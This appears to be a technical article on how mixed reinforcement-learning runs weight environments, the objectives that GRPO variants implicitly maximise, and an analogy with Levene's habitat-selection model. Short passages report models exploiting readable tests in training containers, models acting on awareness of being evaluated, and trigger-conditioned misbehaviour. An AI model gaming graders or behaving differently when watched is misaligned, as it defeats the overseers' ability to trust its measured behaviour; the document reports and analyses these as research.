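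About 4% of the prompts trained a "medium-effort" mode, again by adjusting rewards for length. These prompts covered only mathematics, science and coding, but NVIDIA reports that the effect extended to other kinds of task. Across a set of benchmarks, the finished model uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens in this mode than in its regular mode, and its accuracy is about 9% lower. A small share of the mixture can apparently affect behavior well outside its own environments. Reinforcement learning is not solely responsible for the effect, because supervised training had already introduced the mode.

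### Other published runs

Other developers have also moved towards larger and more varied updates. DeepSeek's R1 run used a quarter as many tasks per update as Nano, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 uses 1,568, about three times as many as Ultra. DeepSeek also used learned graders only near the end of training, whereas NVIDIA now uses preference judges throughout its joint stage.

These numbers do not measure how varied each model's training was. An update with 1,568 tasks from four broad areas could be more or less varied than one with 256 tasks from 21 environments, depending on how much the tasks within each area differ. The developers also start from different models and allow attempts of different lengths.

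### The size of open collections

The supply of public environments has grown quickly. NVIDIA released more than ten environments and over 900,000 tasks with *Nemotron 3 Nano*, and six months later its total had reached 55 environments and 2 million tasks. Prime Intellect's July 2026 release combines work from many research groups and has about 198,000 software tasks in more than 20 programming languages, 137,600 search tasks and 28,600 terminal tasks.

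The 23 collections differ greatly in size. The largest, SWE-smith, has 83,519 tasks made by inserting bugs into working software. SWE-smith and two search collections make up just over half of the release, so sampling tasks uniformly would draw more from these three than from the other 20 combined. A few of the others, such as SWE-bench Verified, are benchmarks intended for testing.

Not every task in the total is usable. For several software collections, Prime Intellect applied the known repair and checked that the tests passed, repeating failed checks up to ten times in case the failure was random. It also ran the tests with no repair at all and removed tasks that passed anyway. The losses varied widely:

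| Collection | Original tasks | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 |

About 52% of the tasks in these five collections remained after the checks. Prime Intellect's total of 365,000 still counts all 32,079 original tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, although its software uses the smaller, checked set by default. Some other collections had not yet gone through the same checks.

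The checks also miss tests that reject a correct repair written differently from the original, because the original always passes its own tests. Zhang and colleagues found such tests in more than half of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged, so even the reduced totals probably overstate the number of tasks with sound graders.

Prime Intellect also hides the tests and expected answers until grading, because a model could read them in some of the original containers. It has seen models exploit such openings in its own training runs. In the July release, grading still happened in the container where the model had worked, but Prime Intellect planned to move it to a separate one.

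### What closed laboratories have not published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed how many environments they use to train their leading models, what share of training each environment gets, how they schedule difficulty, or how many tasks and attempts go into an update. They also have not said which skills they train together and which separately. The detailed evidence about mixtures therefore comes from models with published weights, most of them weaker than the leading closed ones. The size of public collections is a poor guide to how many environments the closed laboratories use, since they can build or buy environments without releasing them.

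## What the combined update maximises

The shares of a mixture appear directly in the usual formula for what a mixed run maximises. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write it as

J = Σ α_d E[R_d]

Here d runs over the domains, α_d is the share of tasks drawn from domain d, R_d is the score from that domain's grader, and E is the average over the domain's tasks and the model's attempts at them. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sum with equal shares. If training follows this formula, each setting of the model's weights has one value of J, and training moves towards settings with higher values.

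However, the training program updates the weights using advantages calculated for groups of attempts, without ever calculating J. Small differences in how it calculates or applies these advantages can change what the run maximises, or mean that it maximises no single quantity.

### From the formula to the update

The *gradient* of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that quantity fastest. If the model passes a pass/fail task with probability p, its average reward on the task is p, so training on J requires ∇p. Nobody can calculate ∇p exactly, because it depends on every response the model could give, so the program estimates it from a sample of attempts. For each attempt, the program multiplies the reward by the gradient of the logarithm of that attempt's probability. The average of these products approaches ∇p as the number of attempts grows.

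Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Subtracting a fixed number would leave the average update unchanged. The group mean is not quite fixed, since each attempt contributes to it, but *GradAlign* (2026) shows that this only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of attempts in the group. With 16 attempts, the update for every task averages 15/16 of its full size, so a run that uses this rule follows the gradient of J.

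GRPO in its original form also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantages given earlier for the moto repair leave this step out. In the group with seven passes and one failure, it would change the advantage of each pass from +0.125 to +0.38 and that of the failure from −0.875 to −2.65.

### Three functions of the success rate

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) works out what this extra step does when rewards are pass or fail. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1−p)). Dividing by it makes the average update ∇p/√(p(1−p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p. This function increases with p and is steepest near 0 and 1.

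Dividing by the group's mean reward instead gives ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. Davis and Recht reach nearly the same result for the simpler method of discarding failed attempts and training on the successful ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns division by the mean into a training method called MaxRL.

All three rules reward an increase in p, but they value the same small increase differently depending on where p starts:

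| Advantage | What training maximises | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward − mean | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (Reward − mean) / standard deviation | 2·arcsin√p | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| (Reward − mean) / mean | log p | 20 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

Under standard-deviation scaling, tasks that the model passes 5% or 95% of the time each count about 2.3 times as much as a task it passes 50% of the time. Under mean scaling, the 5% task counts ten times as much as the 50% task, and the 95% task counts about half as much as the 50% task.

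These weights hold for very large groups. With 16 attempts, the hard task counts only about 1.7 times as much as the medium one under standard-deviation scaling, and about 5.4 times as much under mean scaling. The ratios are lower mainly because many groups at p = 0.05 contain no success. The function that training maximises therefore depends slightly on the group size.

The same trade-off between domains can raise the weighted sum under one function and lower it under another. In the earlier example, where half the tasks were coding and a fifth were office work, the weighted sum of success rates rose by 0.01. Suppose coding went from 50% to 54% and office work from 97% to 92%, with the same success rate on every task in a domain. The weighted sum of 2·arcsin√p then falls, because it gains 0.040 from coding and loses 0.045 from office work. A run without the scaling would favour the change,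 while a run with it would tend to avoid it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. It doesn't change the best possible model for a single question, because all three functions are highest when the model is always right. The same is true for many questions if one model can answer all of them perfectly. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to plain p, and expect the best choice to vary from case to case. They compare the debate to one over two standard loss functions for classifiers, which give similar results with enough data.

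Even if the three functions have the same ideal solution, a real run stops before reaching it, and Tajwar and colleagues found large differences in practice. They trained a small network on a million different mazes, with between 4 and 128 attempts per maze. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat plain mean subtraction with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. For two language models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main mathematics benchmarks. GRPO and plain mean subtraction also pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, whereas MaxRL kept them spread out.

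*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the standard deviation in GRPO as an adaptive step size, which adjusts how far the model moves on each question, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) treats it as part of the objective. The first description is enough for a single question. In a mixed batch, however, the program adds up the contributions of all the tasks and takes one step, so giving tasks different step sizes amounts to giving them different weights.

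### Rewards lose their units

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of an environment's rewards. If a pass earns 10 points instead of 1, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this would undo the effect of its own method, which multiplies each task's pass/fail rewards by a chosen factor. The factor still has an effect if the program only subtracts the mean.

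Dividing conversation scores by 20, as Yin and colleagues did, would therefore have almost no effect in a run with this scaling. A developer can still give an environment more weight by drawing more tasks from it. Reward scale also still matters when an environment adds several rewards together before calculating the advantages, because it determines how much each reward contributes to the total.

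The same cancellation magnifies tiny differences. Four attempts with scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 get the same advantages as four with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the extra 0.01 came from random variation in a judge's scoring, the model trains on that noise with the same weight as on a real success. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum error in a task's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the task's rewards.

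One remedy is to set a minimum for the divisor. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, used a minimum of 0.05 when they trained a model for English and eight Indian languages. In their instruction-following environment, 39% of the groups with any difference in reward had a divisor below that minimum. The scale of the rewards matters again for those groups, so the environment followed two different rules depending on how close together the scores were.

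### Partial credit can leave no objective

With pass/fail rewards, the success rate determines the standard deviation, which is why scaling leads to another function of p. Partial credit breaks this link. Take a task with possible rewards of 0, ½ and 1, and let b be the probability of ½ and c the probability of 1. The mean μ and the variance σ² are

μ = b/2 + c

σ² = b/4 + c − μ²

In a large group, the average update is ∇μ/σ. Its component for b is 1/(2σ) and its component for c is 1/σ. If these were the slopes of some function of b and c, the rate at which the first changes with c would have to equal the rate at which the second changes with b. This requires ∂σ²/∂b to equal ½·∂σ²/∂c. However, ∂σ²/∂b = ¼ − μ and ∂σ²/∂c = 1 − 2μ, so

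∂σ²/∂b − ½·∂σ²/∂c = −¼

The difference is never zero, so ∇μ/σ is not the gradient of any function.

For example, in one state the model might get half marks 80% of the time, full marks 10% of the time and nothing 10% of the time. In a second state, it might get full marks half the time and nothing otherwise. Both states have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.22 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A small gain in the mean therefore counts for about 4.5 times its size in the first state, but only twice its size in the second.

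Raising the mean by 0.01 in the mostly-half-marks state gives a gain of about 0.045. Moving to the all-or-nothing state without changing the mean counts as no gain or loss. Lowering the mean by 0.01 there gives a loss of 0.02, and returning to the starting point, again without changing the mean, counts as no gain or loss. The model is back where it began, yet the gains exceed the losses by about 0.025. This would be impossible if the gains measured progress on a fixed objective, just as a walker who returns to the starting point cannot have climbed more than they descended.

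This is harmless when a task is trained alone, because the update still points in the direction that raises the mean and only its length varies. It becomes a problem when the task shares a model with others. Suppose the model also trains on a pass/fail task with p = 0.5, where gains count double, and a change would raise the partial-credit task's mean by 0.01 but lower p by 0.015. The combined update moves towards the change if the model mostly gets half marks on the partial-credit task (0.045 against 0.03), and away from it if the scores there are all-or-nothing (0.02 against 0.03). The average reward on each task is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference comes from how the scores are spread, and adjusting the overall step size can't remove it.

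In small groups, even the direction of a single task's update can be wrong. *GradAlign* gives an example with three equally likely responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, sampled in groups of two. The true gradient of the average reward makes the middle response less likely, because its reward of 1 is below the average of 1⅓. But in a group of two, standard-deviation scaling removes the size of the difference between rewards and preserves only which is higher. The middle response scores higher than one alternative and lower than the other, so on average the scaled update leaves its logit unchanged.

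Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) prove in *ODRPO* that GRPO has no single objective with groups of two and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Mean scaling fails the same test, though by much less. Its violation disappears in very large groups, where the update becomes the gradient of log μ. The example above shows that GRPO's violation remains even in very large groups.

Patel and colleagues also propose a way to restore an objective. They turn a score from 1 to 10 into a series of pass/fail results (at least 2, at least 3 and so on), scale each result separately and add up the advantages. In large groups, this maximises the sum of arcsin√P over the thresholds, where P is the probability of reaching each one. In their experiments with two small models, the average over three benchmarks was 1% to 3% higher than with the unmodified methods. These gains are weak evidence that having an objective helps, because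 the trained versions also normalised advantages across the batch, which the researchers acknowledge breaks the guarantee that the update maximises an objective.

A simpler solution is to leave out the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this, and so do Mehta and Chen in their recent runs. They use CISPO, a training rule that also limits the weight an update gives to attempts whose probability has changed since the model wrote them. *Maco-RL* (2026) trains on a mixture of agent tasks and compares each attempt with the mean of the others in its group, again without scaling. This avoids the problem with partial credit, because the average update for each task is proportional to ∇μ whatever the number of reward levels. But developers then have to choose the scale of every reward themselves.

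Even this solution assumes that a response's reward does not depend on the other attempts in its group. If a grader only picks the better of two designs, the average reward is ½ however good the designs become, so J cannot rise. The model can still improve by beating its own other attempts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards of this type, including a bonus for varied answers. On a scale measuring the balance between two answers, theory predicted that training with groups of four would settle at 0.875 without standard-deviation scaling and 0.686 with it. A nine-billion-weight model trained with the scaling settled at 0.695.

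### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

Many developers discard groups with identical rewards and generate others in their place. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes the common version of this rule, called dynamic sampling, in which the program draws again until it finds a group with mixed results or reaches a limit. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, give the chance that a group of G attempts at a pass/fail task is mixed:

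1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

With 16 attempts per group, the chance that a group is kept is almost 1 at p = 0.5 but about 0.15 at p = 0.01. If two environments have equal shares and these success rates, the harder one will supply about 13% of the groups that remain. Raj and colleagues conclude that the mixture a developer specifies may not match the one the model trains on. They could not reconstruct the actual mixture in their own runs because their logs did not identify the discarded groups.

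The effect on the objective depends on where the replacements come from. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws twelve times as many tasks as it needs from one shuffled pool and keeps groups with mixed results. If a run with many environments did the same, no environment would lose anything from the discarded groups, because they would have contributed nothing to the update. The replacements would come from all environments in the original proportions, so they would increase every environment's contribution by the same factor. Refilling from the whole pool therefore changes only the size of the step. The harder environment supplies fewer of the remaining groups, but each has a correspondingly larger effect on average.

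If the program instead refills within each environment's quota, it keeps generating groups from the hard environment until mixed ones fill that environment's share. At p = 0.01, this multiplies the environment's weight by about 6.7, compared with almost exactly 1 at p = 0.5. An environment at p = 0.99 gets the same boost, although the model has little left to learn from it. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, the environment at p = 0.01 counts about 13 times as much as the one at p = 0.5.

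Ramesh and colleagues refill within quotas because they think discarding groups without quotas biases the batch towards tasks with more mixed groups. Discarding does skew the number of groups per task, but it leaves the weights in J unchanged. Quotas give each task a fixed share of the useful groups, which is a reasonable goal but a different objective from the average reward.

Quotas can also leave the combined update with no objective to maximise. The multiplier for an environment depends on its share of mixed groups, which its average success rate does not determine. An environment where every task has a success rate of 50% produces almost only mixed groups, while one where the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest produces none. Zhang, Wu and Li compared two versions of a model before reinforcement learning and found that the version with slightly lower average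 accuracy had mixed results on 54.7% of mathematics problems, compared with 46.9% for the other. Two models with the same average reward can therefore give an environment different weights, as in the partial-credit example.

Quotas are less of a problem if they count every group, mixed or not. In *Maco-RL*, each batch has 32 groups, with a planned number from each environment. If one environment is slow, the program waits for it instead of using groups from another. Without this rule, environments that finish quickly could take the places of slower ones, and each environment's weight in the objective would depend partly on its speed.

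### Tasks with large gradients

Sampling tasks equally does not give them equal influence on the model. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models with GRPO, drawing equally often from each task in a mixture. One mixture combined competitive programming, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, mathematics, and questions about financial documents. In the largest model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, it was up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for the others, so the gradient itself was up to almost six times as long.

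When the program averages gradients of such different lengths, the longest largely determine the direction of the step. Wu and colleagues measured improvement as the rise in training reward around several points in the run. They found that the model was not improving more on tasks with longer gradients, so greater improvement does not justify those tasks' greater influence. Programming had the longest gradients but among the smallest improvements, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training.

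Wu and colleagues then drew more tasks from the domains with longer gradients. This raised scores on some of those domains, but average accuracy was lower than with equal sampling in five of six comparisons. Within a task, gradients were longer when advantages were larger, but this did not hold between tasks. Training reward and the length of prompts or responses did not explain the differences either. They attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks but do not identify them.

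The imbalance in gradient length does not mean that the run has the wrong objective, although it has been called a bias. The gradient of the weighted sum J is the weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, and a task's gradient is long when its term in J responds strongly to small changes in the model's parameters. Such tasks will dominate a run that follows the gradient of J for as long as their gradients remain long. The imbalance affects which tasks the model improves on first, and therefore which ones it has learned when training stops. Making all the gradients equally long would change the tasks' relative weights in the sum, and those weights would keep changing during training.

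The average can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. For a small step, one task's update helps another if their gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposite ones. In a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, tool use and safety, Yu, Luo and colleagues found that the helpful and harmful effects were both substantial but nearly cancelled out. The near-zero total could be mistaken for a sign that the tasks didn't affect one another.

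### When a run has one objective

A mixed run maximises J if its environments have fixed shares, each response's reward depends only on the task and the response, and the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The responses must also come from the current model, or from one close enough to make little difference. The program can discard groups with identical rewards as long as it replaces them with groups drawn from the whole mixture. Each update is noisy, but on average it points towards a higher weighted sum of rewards.

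If every reward is pass or fail, a run with standard-deviation scaling still has one objective, but that objective is the average of a transformed success rate. It gives hard and nearly solved tasks more weight than J does, and it doesn't depend on the developer's choice of reward scale. If the mixture includes rubrics with partial credit, the scaled update has no objective in general. The same is true when the program fills quotas with mixed groups, unless all the tasks in each environment have the same success rate.

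The combined update also depends on how it accounts for the length of attempts. Yu, Luo and colleagues divide the whole batch's update by the total number of tokens, which scales every attempt by the same factor. The original version of GRPO instead divides each attempt's contribution by its own length. In a mixture of one-page proofs and software repairs with hundreds of actions, dividing by each attempt's length greatly reduces the weight of each token in the repairs. It also penalises a long failure less per token than a short one, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

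A run can also have a clear objective at each step that changes during training, as when a curriculum changes which tasks the program draws or developers change a length penalty between phases. Ramesh and colleagues adjust the shares according to how the model is doing. They first tried to maximise the reward on whichever task was currently worst. This is a single objective, though not a weighted sum, and it worked badly because almost all the weight went to one task while the others stagnated. They then also took each task's recent improvement into account, so a task's weight depends on how the model reached its current state as well as on its current performance. With this rule and their quotas, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with standard GRPO.

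Despite these departures, the program still adds the contributions from all environments into one update to a single set of weights, so the mixture does not become a set of separate objectives. This is true even when no function describes the whole run. At every step, there is a definite amount that a gain in one environment counts against a loss in another, but that amount shifts as the model's scores change.

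## How far selection in several habitats is a good comparison

In 1953, the geneticist Howard Levene published the best-known model of how a population changes when its members live in several habitats but breed together. A mixed training run has a similar structure, since many environments act on one set of weights. Levene's model shows that a system can have both separate niches and a single objective.

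### Levene's model

In Levene's model, each generation goes through four steps:

1. The young scatter at random over the habitats, whatever their type.
2. Within each habitat, the types that suit it do better.
3. Each habitat contributes a fixed share of the breeding adults, c_i for habitat i, however well or badly its occupants did.
4. Adults from all the habitats mix and breed.

Biologists call this *soft selection*. It is realistic when each habitat has limited room, so that its occupants compete mainly with one another. In 1955 the geneticist Everett Dempster published a similar model, now called *hard selection*, in which each habitat contributes adults in proportion to the average fitness of its occupants. Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, places the two at the extremes of a broad range. He expects soft selection to apply to plants, while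 animals may follow many schemes.

Suppose two habitats have equal shares. Type A has a fitness of 3 in the first habitat and 0.5 in the second, while type a has a fitness of 1 in both. Fitness is the average number of offspring an individual leaves before any limit on room applies. Offspring have the same type as their parent.

If each habitat starts with 50 individuals of each type, the first ends up with 150 A and 50 a, and the second with 25 A and 50 a. Hard selection counts all 275 equally, so A makes up 64% of the next generation. Soft selection gives each habitat half the places. A has 75% of the first half and 33% of the second, or 54% overall. The same calculation from other starting points gives:

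| Share of A now | Next generation, hard selection | Next generation, soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 15% |
| 50% | 64% | 54% |
| 75% | 84% | 75% |
| 95% | 97% | 94% |

Under hard selection, A takes over completely because its average fitness is 1.75, compared with 1 for a. Under soft selection, the population settles at 75% A. When A is common, its carriers in the first habitat mostly compete with one another for a fixed number of places, so their high fitness gains them little. In the second habitat, a has twice the fitness of most of its competitors. When a is rare, its numbers therefore multiply by ½·(1/3) + ½·(1/0.5) = 1.17 per generation. When A is rare, its numbers multiply by 1.75. Each type grows when it is rare, so neither can disappear.

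Gallet, Froissart and Ravigné (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of the impact of hard and soft selection regimes*, tested this with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each resistant to a different antibiotic. They grew both strains in two tubes, each with a low dose of one of the antibiotics, then pooled bacteria from the tubes and used the mixture to start the next pair. For soft selection, they took the same number of cells from each tube. For hard selection, they took the same volume, so a tube with denser growth contributed more cells. The strains coexisted longer under soft selection, which could also give the rarer strain a systematic advantage.

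An earlier experiment with algae had found no difference between the two regimes. Gallet and colleagues explain that its habitats contained different mixtures of nutrients, and that doing well in one did not require doing badly in another. Without that trade-off, even soft selection does not favour keeping several types. In a different experiment with bacteria, coexistence again lasted longer on average under soft selection, but the diversity eventually disappeared because generalist strains evolved whose resistance reduced their fitness less. Niches can therefore maintain specialists for a while, but a generalist can still replace them.

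### The quantity that soft selection raises

Let x_k be the frequency of type k, w_ki its fitness in habitat i, and m_i the average fitness in that habitat, so that m_i = Σ_k x_k w_ki. Under soft selection, the frequency in the next generation is

x_k′ = x_k Σ_i c_i w_ki / m_i

Now define

F = Σ_i c_i log m_i

The slope of F with respect to x_k is Σ_i c_i w_ki / m_i, which is also the factor by which type k multiplies. So the types that grow fastest are those that raise F most steeply.

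To see that F never falls, let q_ki = x_k w_ki / m_i, which is the share of type k in habitat i after selection. The average fitness in habitat i then changes by a factor of Σ_k q_ki (x_k′/x_k). Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

F′ − F ≥ Σ_i c_i Σ_k q_ki log(x_k′/x_k) = Σ_k x_k′ log(x_k′/x_k)

The last step holds because the average of q_ki over the habitats, weighted by their shares, is x_k′. The right-hand side is the relative entropy between the new and old populations, a measure of how much they differ. It is never negative and is zero only if the population has not changed, so F rises in every generation until the population stops changing.

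Bürger gives a proof for organisms with two copies of each gene and concludes that the population cannot cycle or behave chaotically. With one copy, as in the example, F also has a single peak, so the population reaches the same final mix from any starting mix that contains both types.

In the example, F is 0 when everyone is a, 0.203 when everyone is A, and 0.223 at 75% A. The average fitness over both habitats is 1.75 when everyone is A but 1.56 at 75% A, so soft selection doesn't maximise average fitness. Hard selection raises average fitness, and Bürger shows that it works like selection in a single habitat with averaged fitnesses.

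A population in many niches can therefore have one quantity that always rises. This quantity has the same form as the log p objective that a training run follows when it divides each advantage by the group's mean reward. In both cases, success counts only relative to the average of the local competitors. Hard selection corresponds in the same way to the plain weighted sum J. These correspondences are inferences from the formulas, not established results. Bürger discusses only populations, and Tajwar and colleagues arrived at log p through statistics. A habitat here corresponds to a single task, not a whole environment, because GRPO only compares attempts at the same task.

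The choice of formula matters most when improving on one task worsens performance on another. *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models* (Kisdi, 2001) discusses a case where a type's fitnesses in two habitats always add up to 1. Under soft selection, the winning type's fitness in each habitat equals that habitat's share.

Suppose a model cannot tell two pass/fail tasks apart, so its success rates on them add up to 100%, and the tasks make up 60% and 40% of training. The log p objective is highest when the model succeeds 60% of the time on the first task and 40% on the second. The plain weighted sum is highest at 100% and 0%. The objective with standard-deviation scaling is also highest there, because arcsin√p + arcsin√(1−p) is the same for every p, so a gain on the first task outweighs the equal loss on the second. GRPO in its original form uses this scaling. It compares attempts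 locally, as soft selection does, but here its objective is highest at the same outcome as under hard selection.

Trade-offs need not be linear. Kisdi shows that one generalist can hold its own if intermediate types do better than a straight-line compromise between specialists, whereas several types can persist if intermediates do worse. In one version, fitness falls off in a bell curve around each habitat's ideal type. The population splits into different types if

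D² > 1 / (c(1 − c))

Here D is the distance between the two ideals, in standard deviations of the curve, and c is the share of one habitat. D must exceed 2 if the shares are equal, and 3.3 if one habitat has a 10% share. By analogy, an environment with a small share of the mixture would have to differ more from the others before training favoured a separate behaviour for it, at least in a model that couldn't recognise it.

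### One network instead of a population

Natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce at different rates, but a training run has only one network. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, resolve this by treating every pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. The frequency of a pair is the probability of that prompt and answer occurring together. They then derive the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes:

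change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly a pair shows the trait, and ω is its new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if pairs that show the trait tend to become more probable. Δs is the change in a pair's trait score. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because an answer's text doesn't change.

Suppose that 20% of answers include a check of the working, and an update multiplies the probability of each of these by 1.04 and each of the others by 0.99. The covariance between including a check and the multiplier is then 0.008, so the share of answers with a check rises from 20% to 20.8%. This can happen even if the reward includes no term for checking.

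Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but they made an unrewarded trait more common among the better answers in one case and among the worse answers in another. GRPO made the trait more common in the first case and less common in the second, and the Price equation reproduced the curves.

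This justifies saying that traits spread or decline in a single model. It doesn't show that training works like natural selection, because the equation follows from the definition of an average. The equation would also hold for training on worked examples or any other change in the probabilities.

Responses in a network also don't reproduce independently. In biology, the *replicator equation* describes a population in which each type grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar formula for training on checked rewards, with an added factor linking each pair of responses, since an update on one also changes the other. As a result, a correct strategy can become less probable if it is less general than the alternatives, whereas a type in Levene's model becomes rarer only by leaving fewer offspring than its competitors.

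The replicator equation is also only an approximation of ordinary training, as *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) points out. The two differ most for rare behaviours. Under the replicator equation, two responses with the same advantage grow at the same relative rate, even if one has a probability of 50% and the other 1%. In a simple policy with one adjustable score, or logit, for each response, ordinary gradient training raises each logit in proportion to the response's current probability, so the rare response's logit rises 50 times more slowly.

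The rare response is also missing from most groups of 16 attempts, so the model seldom learns from it. Levene's model maintains diversity because rare types recover, but in training a rare behaviour may disappear before the run can reinforce it, even when the same objective favours it.

### Rewards as a common currency

Surviving offspring are a common unit across habitats, because a gene's frequency depends on how many copies survive, regardless of where they were born. Rewards from different graders have no common unit. This seems a serious problem for the comparison, but it affects hard and soft selection differently.

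Soft selection doesn't need a common scale of fitness across habitats, because its formula contains only the ratio of a type's fitness to the local average. Multiplying every fitness in one habitat by ten changes nothing, and the habitats' fixed shares determine their relative importance. Under hard selection, the same change would make that habitat contribute far more adults. Dividing advantages by the group's mean or standard deviation cancels the units of reward, as the ratio does in soft selection, so the lack of a common scale is a problem mainly for runs that only subtract the mean.

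In either case, a developer has to decide how much each environment counts in training, based on what the model should be good at. In nature, a habitat's share depends on how many individuals it can support. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question whether every goal can be expressed through a single reward. A goal can be expressed this way only if the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms, one of which is that any two outcomes can be ranked. The paper gives happiness and justice as values that some philosophers consider impossible to compare. A training run that mixes environments trades them off against each other even if nobody has considered how they compare.

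Abel and colleagues also criticise treating learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop. They suggest viewing it as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving without necessarily reaching an optimum. This view suits mixed runs, which stop long before the model performs perfectly and often change their tasks along the way. However, it doesn't favour many niches over one objective, since a population in a single unchanging habitat also adapts. Its main consequence is that predicting what a model will be like at the end of a run requires knowing which behaviours training strengthens first, as well as which policy would score best.

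### Developers as breeders

Developers choose environments to produce particular abilities, change the mixture when the results disappoint them, and keep or discard whole runs. No one designs a natural habitat to produce a particular animal, so selective breeding is a better comparison in this respect. A farmer who wants more milk controls both the animals' conditions and which of them breed, but the animals inherit their traits the same way wild ones do.

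Breeding can also have unplanned effects. In a passage that Soubki and colleagues quote, Darwin warned that a breeder "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". The developers' intentions affect the training update only through the tasks, graders and shares they choose, so Levene's model can still describe what happens within a run.

Developers add another round of selection when they choose between runs, and their criteria may not match the reward. They look at benchmark scores, safety tests and their own impressions of the model. A trait that slightly lowers reward can survive if it helps a version pass these checks, and developers may eliminate one that raises reward by discarding the run in which they notice it. J and F both leave out this stage, so neither fully explains which traits reach the released model.

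### Recognising the environment

In Levene's model, an individual lands in a habitat at random and has the same type wherever it lands. A language model can often identify the kind of task from its instructions and tools, and may recognise subtler differences too. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

This is the biggest departure from the original model, because it removes the trade-off that kept both types in the population. Suppose a third type behaves like A in the first habitat and like a in the second, so that its fitness is 3 and 1. It would replace both types under either kind of selection. If recognising the habitat reduced its fitness in both places, it would still replace them as long as the reduction was less than 12.5% under hard selection or 25% under soft selection.

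One genotype can also produce different forms or behaviours in different conditions, which biologists call *phenotypic plasticity*. According to *Rapid evolution of phenotypic plasticity in patchy habitats*, classical models found that selection across several habitats can favour developmental switches of this kind. The comparison therefore still holds, but a well-trained model often corresponds to one plastic organism rather than a population of specialists. Recognising the environment probably takes a language model little extra computation, because it has to read the prompt anyway, though storing separate behaviours uses some of the network's capacity.

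### Generalists, conditional policies and churn

In 2026, alignment researchers proposed a classification of what training on several objectives may produce. The outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and on how much useful structure they share:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Much shared structure** | Ecological generalist | Ecological generalist |
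| **Little shared structure** | Conditional policy | Strategy churn |

An *ecological generalist* has one mechanism that works everywhere, such as a habit of testing code before submitting it. A *conditional policy* detects which environment it is in and uses largely separate behaviour for each. *Strategy churn* occurs when each phase of training partly overwrites what the model learned in the previous one. The researchers expect real models to combine all three.

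Tasks can be easy to tell apart and still need the same skill. *TRON* (2026), which trains models on visual reasoning, found that training on one group of tasks transferred better to tasks that needed the same capability than to tasks that shared a visual format. An environment's appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether it forms its own niche.

Critics doubt that a conditional policy is a distinct category, because a policy that recognises its environment and acts suitably in each one also does well everywhere, and so meets the given definition of a generalist. Similarly, a model trained to misbehave only when it sees a trigger can be described as having one strategy of waiting for the trigger, or two behaviours with a switch between them. Those who proposed the distinction accept that the categories overlap and that one can contain another. The distinction still matters for predicting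 behaviour in an unfamiliar environment, where a conditional policy may have no suitable behaviour to switch to.

Another criticism is that the classification leaves out how long training stays on each objective. In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on regression problems and gradually changed the set of problems. Some networks kept relearning the current set, while others found a general method that also worked on past and future sets. Relearning was more likely when the set changed slowly. The proposers responded by treating frequent changes as part of the pressure to share structure. They have not yet put the classification into mathematical form, so it doesn't predict the point at which one outcome replaces another.

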